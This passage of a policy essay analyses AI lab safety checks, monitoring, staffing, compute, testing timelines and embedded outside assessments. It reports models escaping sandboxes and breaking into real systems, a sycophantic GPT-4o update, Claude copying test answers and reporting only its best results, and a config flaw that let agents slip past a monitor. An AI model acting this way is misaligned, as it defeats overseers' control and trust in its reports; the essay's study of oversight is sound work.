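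Releasing a model also helps labs test later ones. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, replays conversations that people had with earlier models, so it depends on earlier releases. For common problems in chat, this is a strong argument for releasing models in steps.

But the long-running model had only a limited group of internal users, and OpenAI was monitoring them. OpenAI's findings therefore support careful, gradual exposure more than they support public release. The GPT-4o case also shows that a company can miss a problem even with hundreds of millions of users if it looks at the wrong measurements.

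The assumption of gradual progress is less secure. The long-running model, which was more persistent than its predecessors, worked for an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. Persistence may have improved gradually, but the effect was sudden, because a model that stopped after 50 minutes would not have gotten out. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

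The hardest assumption to defend is that the company can correct failures in time. With monitoring, it can respond only after an attempt has begun. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that agents leave people less opportunity to intervene because they act on their own. A company can tolerate a weekend's delay in correcting a model's tone, but agents like those that attacked Hugging Face can do serious damage within hours.

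OpenAI accepts that its approach has limits and says that some future models may be too risky to release normally. It might then restrict a model to a controlled environment or to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model has produced. The last option would give the public some of the benefits but would greatly reduce what OpenAI could learn from public use.

### The case for starting in training

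METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) sets out the main argument for earlier checks. Testing just before sale works well for products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can also endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company, if somebody steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues a harmful goal of its own. Tests before public release come too late to guard against these dangers if staff are already using the model.

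METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test it for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommended that they secure the model's weights before building anything more powerful, monitor internal use, and tell the public more about unreleased models. A few months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this stage had little governance.

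Their co-author Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. He wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

The Hugging Face breach confirmed METR's warning about models pursuing harmful goals before release, since the main model behind it was never meant for the public. The problem may also be larger than the known incidents suggest. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is only an allegation, and the incidents could range from trivial to very serious.

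METR gave no examples of theft or employee misuse, so those parts of its case rest more on reasoning, though its reasoning about theft is strong. If a company stops using a model internally or withdraws it from the public, the risks from that use largely end. But stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights remain on the company's computers. In this respect, METR considers training much less reversible than release.

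Hobbhahn's claim is much more convincing for smart misaligned models, which he was writing about, but it is too broad if it covers every kind of harm. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't get it from a model that only OpenAI's staff can use, so for that person release is still the most important barrier. METR was more careful and said that testing before release was probably necessary but not enough.

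Earlier checks also have a weakness, because they examine an unfinished model. Before GPT-4o was released in 2024, more than 100 outside testers had several months with versions at different stages of training and safety work, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That gave OpenAI time to fix the problems they found, but the testing couldn't reveal a fault introduced by an update in April 2025. Early tests are therefore very useful when they find a problem, but a good result soon goes out of date as the model changes.

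Early tests can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed, so testing earlier protects people only if the company can do it safely. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it remains hard to contain something much smarter than its makers.

Internal monitoring covers some of the time between tests. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that companies at least log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of deception, and follow up on anything worrying. A stronger system could interrupt the most urgent cases as they happen. Anthropic's search of old test transcripts was the weaker kind of check, and it found break-ins long after they had happened.

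### Which check can act in time

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. The table compares the checks for each type of harm and lists open-weight models in a separate row because their developers can do little after release.

| Harm | Checks during training | Tests just before release | Monitoring during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a closed model | Show early which safeguards the model will need | In time, if they find weak safeguards and the company fixes them | In time for repeated or slow misuse; may be too late for one catastrophic answer |
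| Misuse of an open-weight model | In time, if filtered training data keeps dangerous knowledge out | Last chance to stop the release | The developer can't see or stop most use |
| Misbehaviour in internal use | In time, if they lead to better training or delay staff access | Too late if staff already have access | In time only if a person or system stops the model quickly |
| Theft of the model | In time, if the company improves security before the weights become valuable | Too late if the weights are already exposed | May interrupt a theft, but can't recover a copy |
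| Slow social harm | Can remove known causes, such as a reward that favours flattery | Can find known patterns, but usually too short for gradual effects | The main check, if the company measures the right things |

The traditional focus on release best fits the risk of misuse of closed models. The filters and account rules that protect against misuse are often finished only shortly before launch, so earlier tests can't fully check them. Monitoring helps with crimes that take many steps, such as a long fraud, because the company can ban the account partway through.

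A test before public release may come months too late to catch a model misbehaving inside the company. The same test is useful if staff run it before they start using the model. Defining "before release" as before anyone uses the model for practical work would therefore resolve some of the dispute about when to test.

Capability tests help least against theft. A company can learn from them that its model would be valuable to a criminal or a foreign government, but only security can keep them from stealing it. If a thief gets the weights, the model becomes much like an open-weight one, except that the developer may not know who has it.

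Slow social harm is the strongest case for monitoring. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, a review of the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT found that the model had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, over months and many separate chats. Ziosi and colleagues use the case to show how harm can build up across many interactions, while developers often test models on short ones. A monitor that followed an account over time could detect such a pattern, but it would have to examine some of people's most private conversations.

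Formal release policies give these harms less attention. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, excludes harms that are slow and can be remedied. This is reasonable because it keeps the framework focused on catastrophes, but it leaves slow harms to ordinary product decisions, where engagement can count for more than preventing harm, as it seems to have with GPT-4o.

### Where the approaches fit together and where they compete

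In principle, a company can run early tests, test again before release, and monitor the model afterward. OpenAI, which argues most strongly for learning from how people use its models, still calls testing before release essential. The checks also complement each other. Early tests give a company time to build safeguards, release tests show where those safeguards are weak, and monitoring supplies realistic cases for the next round of tests.

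Testing before release and continuous monitoring compete for computing power and staff. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. The company also says stricter research environments have caused significant costs and delays. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, which is sensible but leaves other work waiting.

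Better release tests are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require his team to buy information about unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with twenty flaws, the number in OpenAI's newer ExploitBench set, would cost $1–2 million. The test would lose much of its value once models could solve it.

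A developer with limited money should therefore spend it where it would reduce risk most. After 10,000 test runs without a failure, another 10,000 would only halve the highest plausible failure rate, and only if the tests resemble real use. Monitoring a group of powerful agents that nobody is watching would probably reduce risk much more. A company about to publish a model's weights can't monitor most users, so it should instead spend far more on training data and tests before release.

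A company can't learn from broad public use of a model while withholding it from the public, and more money would not resolve that conflict. Companies usually compromise by giving a small group access first, which works well for finding common faults with less exposure. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such limited releases lose most of the benefits of public release, because the wider public still doesn't see what the model can do. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it suggests reversing the usual order and releasing the model publicly before the company uses it for its own research. That would prevent a company from building its next model with one that outsiders had never seen. It would also expose the public to misuse before the company had much experience with the model, so it makes sense only for models whose safeguards have already withstood serious attacks.

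## Staff, computing power and time for safety work

Every safety check on a model requires staff, computing power and time, as well as somebody with the authority to act on a bad result. AI companies publish very little about how much of this their safety teams get, so the public evidence comes mainly from outsiders' estimates, former employees' accounts, and admissions in the companies' incident reports. The admissions are the most useful because they sometimes connect a shortage to a particular failure. A low headcount or a prominent resignation doesn't show that a company skipped a test, though it may suggest that the company is neglecting safety.

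### How many people work on safety

In March, Olson (2026) published a count of safety staff at four labs in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The labs had declined to give the Bloomberg columnist figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It found 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

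Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives figures for OpenAI and xAI. Subtracting the known figures from the total leaves about 50 people for Google DeepMind, but this estimate is only as accurate as the rounded figures used to calculate it.

| Company | Safety staff found by Glass.ai |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | About 50, by subtraction |
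| xAI | Two or three |

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or prevent them from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws. This definition raises the count, but a search of public profiles also misses people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

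OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic added that safety work was part of all its key teams. The objection is reasonable, because a LinkedIn profile is unlikely to show that a product engineer spent three months on security. But the companies know how many people they employ and what those people do, so they could easily settle the question by publishing a count of their safety staff and the definition they used.

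*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the whole field, including nonprofits and universities, had the equivalent of 604 full-time technical safety staff. The figure for the big labs also covers non-technical work, so dividing it by 604 would not show what share of the field works at those labs.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of whether the checks get done. A better measure would be how many alerts and training environments are waiting for a person to review them, and how long they have waited.

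### When there are too few reviewers

Manual review is the first check to suffer from a shortage of people. Suppose that a company's agents produce a million records of activity a day, that its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and that a person needs 15 minutes to deal with each alert. The daily work is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 15 minutes = 250 hours

or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts seven days a week would take about 44 people working five days each, before holidays and sick leave. That is more than a third of the safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic, and they would be looking only at false alarms.

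With ten reviewers on duty instead of 31, the company could leave 680 of the 1,000 daily alerts unread or spend less than five minutes on each alert. Hurried reviewers are more likely to dismiss a real problem, although the records may look better because every alert gets an answer. The company could also make the monitor less sensitive. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, about three shifts would be enough, but the monitor might also miss more dangerous behaviour. Labs therefore put several automated reviewers between the monitor and the human reviewers.

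Even with better automation, labs still need people available at night and on weekends. OpenAI expects staff to judge its most serious alerts within 30 minutes, day or night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Whoever is on duty also has to know enough about the work to tell an attack from an authorised test.

The best-documented shortage of this kind was at Anthropic, where a backlog of unvetted training environments in spring 2026 led to the month-long freeze. Overwork may be why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings, but the company hasn't said so, and people make the same mistake for other reasons.

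### Moving staff to security

In its post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April because the company thought its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences. Some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers also worked temporarily on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

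The transfer involved more people than Glass.ai had found in all of Anthropic's safety work a few weeks before. It led Anthropic to make improvements such as reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

But Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The earliest incident in which Claude models broke into real systems also happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office points out that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

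Anthropic had enough engineers to harden its own computers that spring, but nobody made sure that the tests run by partners got the same attention. Because the failure was in how the company assigned its engineers, hiring more people would not necessarily have prevented it.

### Whether automated researchers can replace people

AI models already read most alerts first, and labs hope the models can also take over some safety research. In a study from August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to fix ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Working on one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the other model, tested it and tried again. A monitoring agent read every method before it ran, partly to stop Claude from teaching the other model to copy Claude's behaviour.

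Anthropic scored each method by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, equivalent to raising a model's score from 40 to 91 out of 100. Its results across the ten failures ranged from 26% to 96%. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

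Six experienced safety researchers who worked on deception closed 20% of the gap on average. The comparison favored Claude because the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best human proposal also did far better than the average one, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. Anthropic treats the result mainly as a reason to have Claude find promising methods that people can refine.

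In a second experiment, which was closer to real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, taken before most of its normal alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If this result holds up, it could save safety researchers a lot of trial and error.

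But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because models tend to learn to cheat at that stage. The method also needs a test that measures the failure, so somebody still has to decide what to look for. Anthropic wrote tests for the behaviour behind the 2026 break-ins only after the break-ins had happened, so an automated researcher couldn't have improved Claude's score on them beforehand.

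Automated researchers also need supervision. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts from the study, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Claude is known to have copied test answers from a remote service and reported only its best results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. However, Anthropic warns that future models may not. The more safety research a lab automates, the more it depends on monitoring, which also takes staff and computing power.

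### Computing power

When a lab is short of computing power, it can run fewer tests, give the model less time on each one, or monitor less of what its models do. Each of these cuts makes a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power in 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on the safety of much more advanced AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as 20% of the company's total computing power for the team, while Mint describes it as 20% for safety research. Within a year, Leike resigned, complaining that the team was "struggling for compute", and OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

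Leike led the team, so his complaint is strong evidence that it had less computing power than it needed. It doesn't show how much the team received, and neither account includes an example of an experiment that the shortage prevented. Promises like this are also difficult to check, because a company's total computing power grows as it buys more chips, the promise may cover one year or several, and a lab could relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

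OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring adds about 20% is more specific. The figure happens to match the promise of 2023, but Help Net Security reports that it refers only to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power used to run those models. That is a much smaller base. If monitored inference used 30% of a lab's computing power, monitoring would add 6% to the total:

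0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

The 30% is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real share. It does say that the cost varies between kinds of training and testing. A lab that trains agents mainly on long tasks would probably monitor a larger share of its work and spend more on monitoring.

Monitoring that uses 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers seems worthwhile, given the damage from the Hugging Face breach. Before July, OpenAI left the tests behind the breach unmonitored to concentrate on work it considered riskier. This suggests it was rationing something, perhaps computing power, but it hasn't said it lacked the machines.

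Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk tests, in a few cases live, but generally had automated reviewers read only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers read a random share s of transcripts and m of them contain a serious incident, the chance of missing every incident is

(1 − s)ᵐ

Anthropic eventually found four incidents. A 10% sample would have missed all four about 66% of the time, and a 50% sample about 6% of the time, even if the reviewers recognised every incident they read. Anthropic hasn't published the share it sampled, so these figures only illustrate the risk. Sampling works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding a handful of break-ins among many thousands of ordinary transcripts.

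### Time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its newer model o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, but had done so only with older and weaker models.

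Johannes Heidecke, who then led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less when a new model makes those tests too easy and somebody has to invent better ones.

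Later figures are more mixed than the newspaper's comparison suggests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods stated in system cards and testers' reports. miclchen used Claude for the research and checked some of the results by hand. The list includes only published periods, so it may not be typical.

| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
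|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited red-teamers | About two and a half months, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
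| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had at least 15 days to test o3, so the report that testers had only days can't be true of all testers. METR also had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. Among the models listed after GPT-5, however, the longest testing period is the two weeks METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The list ends with GPT-5.5, and the main public evidence for later models is the testers' complaints to Axios in July 2026.

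The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most serious risks. Three business days is 15% of that. Some tests need far less time. A six-hour search broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example, but if it had found nothing, that would have been little evidence that the safeguards worked.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest documented example of how a short testing period affects safety work. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January, ahead of the release on 5 February. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic still released the model, after other tests. Readers of the system card could at least see that this check was missing, which is better than giving them a weak result that looks complete.

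More computing power can't fully make up for less testing time. Anthropic's test sessions that reached real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In three days, a tester could run hundreds of these sessions side by side, but only about two in a row. If the first set shows something strange, the tester has to think of an explanation, change the conditions and run the test again. The developer then has to fix the fault and let somebody test the repair. When the release date is fixed, this follow-up work suffers first.

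### Authority

A safety team with plenty of staff, computing power and time may still lack the authority to delay a release, in which case its tests don't affect the decision. In one documented example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with a sycophantic GPT-4o update, and managers released it anyway. Departures and reorganisations may also show that safety staff are losing influence, but they are weaker evidence because people also leave for better jobs.

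The largest wave of departures came after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. By May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had reportedly fired two others for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

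In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about these risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, a senior executive who had just left, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. These accounts are good evidence of conflict, but none identifies a test that OpenAI skipped because somebody had left. Several of the people concerned, including Leike, went on to do safety work at Anthropic.

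People leave AI labs for varied reasons, as two resignations in February 2026 show. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would push the company to make users more dependent on it. Her warning was about the business model and had little to do with whether OpenAI tested its models properly.

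In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and moved its senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied dissolving the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also treats the matter as disputed.

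The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, with specialists in separate groups under one head of safety. Moving experts closer to the people who build the models could make the experts more effective, but it could also leave nobody responsible for the overall judgement. OpenAI continued the assessments and published its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. Heidecke had left the company shortly before, so the leadership had changed even if the team survived.

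### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang bears more directly on safety checks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. In September, the company's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

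OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The company repeated this on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It added that its investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anybody for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

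The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

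All three had also been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI harder to understand or control. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising such concerns. The three say they were given different reasons, though their meetings took place at the same time. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds the reasons weak and the differences suspicious. His doubt is fair, but one investigation can uncover different breaches by different people, and OpenAI might be unable to describe a leak of secret designs without revealing more about them.

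Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. OpenAI did lose its main technical contact for an outside investigation, and the co-leader of its safety-case programme, on the same day. No public evidence shows that a test stopped as a result, and OpenAI later signed agreements with outside assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Even if the company had good reasons, staff who don't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid useful ones that are allowed.

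### What an internal audit function would add

In cases like this, somebody who doesn't report to the managers involved could examine the evidence without making it public. Many banks and listed companies employ such people as internal auditors, who check whether controls work in practice and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could work at an AI lab.

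They divide the work into three levels. The first three columns below summarise their analysis, and the last applies it to events of 2026.

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | A question they could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid and filters reliable | Quickly | Did the GPT-5.5 safeguards that went on sale match the ones testers had attacked? |
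| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Which of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were running without a monitor? |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowest | Why did a run continue for two and a half hours after the alert of 20 September? |

The second and third levels would probably add the most. Labs already pay outsiders to test models, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone independent checks whether the wider organisation follows its own safety rules. These audits cost less than testing models, because ordinary security and governance auditors already have many of the skills they need. For example, an auditor wouldn't have needed to understand Astra's reasoning to discover that some tests had no monitor.

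An audit could also show the board where resources are short. A safety manager may hesitate to tell the chief executive that 700 alerts a day go unread, or that a test needs another three weeks. An auditor can count the unread alerts and report the number to the directors, who might still do nothing but could no longer claim they hadn't been told.

Audits would be hard to schedule. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases between visits. They recommend checking different things at different intervals. Frequent audits would take up safety staff's time, since they would have to explain their work to auditors while still doing it.

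The auditors' independence is another problem. A lab's own auditors would know its systems well but depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm would be more independent, but hiring one would put more secrets at risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists who get different levels of access. The chief auditor would need protection from the executives being audited, such as a rule that only the board could dismiss them. Even then, the findings would go to the board, and the public would see only what the company chose to publish.

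## Outside assessors and legal duties

An internal auditor can tell the directors that a safety rule isn't working, but the public learns about it only if someone, such as an outside assessor, is free to publish. So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to let assessors in, what to show them and what to let them publish. Laws in Europe and several American states now limit that choice a little, but they mostly require companies to describe their safety work and only sometimes require them to let anyone check it.

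### What an assessor needs

Suppose a company claims that its models have never tried to get around its monitors during internal use. To check this, an outside team needs records of what the models did, including activity that no monitor flagged. Trying to provoke such behaviour in the finished model wouldn't show whether it had happened during internal use. If the team finds something odd in the records, it needs earlier checkpoints to work out when the behaviour began, training records to see what rewarded it, and help from staff who know which logs are incomplete. All of this takes time. The team also has to be free to publish its conclusion and to say what the company refused to show it, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a clean result came from a restricted search.

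Publishing the records would reveal a lot about how a company trains its models. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer can instead study the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. It accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming takes a separate skill, which one team can build up and use at several companies, provided that such reviews become normal and don't depend on a single cooperative developer. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

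Most outside testers have had much less access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model remotely. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

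That access is fairly generous for measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, and API access is enough to check some of those claims. But METR couldn't have learned through an API that some of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would be running without a monitor a few weeks later.

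### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that they should get the same access as the company's employees who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. Regulators already send people on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

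In March 2026, METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so a monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. Because the flaw was in the software around the model, testing the model through an API would probably never have revealed it.

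METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in July and August, was a second and narrower embedded assessment.

Companies worry that embedded assessors will learn their secrets, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. But giving assessors deep access remotely also has risks, because the developer has to expose credentials over the internet and trust the assessor's security. When assessors work on site, the company can supply the computers, supervise the work and inspect whatever leaves the building. It can also require a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor under such strict rules may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival.

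A company's fear of what assessors will find is harder to address. The assessors' notes may become evidence in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as letting the developer check a report for factual errors and publish a reply. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. I think that would defeat the purpose, because developers would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. At the very least, the assessor should be able to announce that the developer withdrew.

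Their own recommendations are much stricter. Assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A company could refuse a request for information only if it gave the assessor a specific reason. It could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would say whether the removals affected the conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

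Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include allowing time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers often allow such a delay because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

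On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire makes interpretability tools. The table draws on their own descriptions and the terms TheZvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
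| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Covers one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
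| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety-case documents | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, compared with three weeks in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and another on tests, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for something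 to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This partly protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account is often most valuable when no document supports it.

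Transluce published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and a workspace, but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

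The restriction on internal models matters most. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a model like IM1, the main one behind the Hugging Face breach, it couldn't publish that result. Transluce could still report it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. That is much better than nobody seeing it, but the committee is part of OpenAI, the organisation being assessed.

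Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

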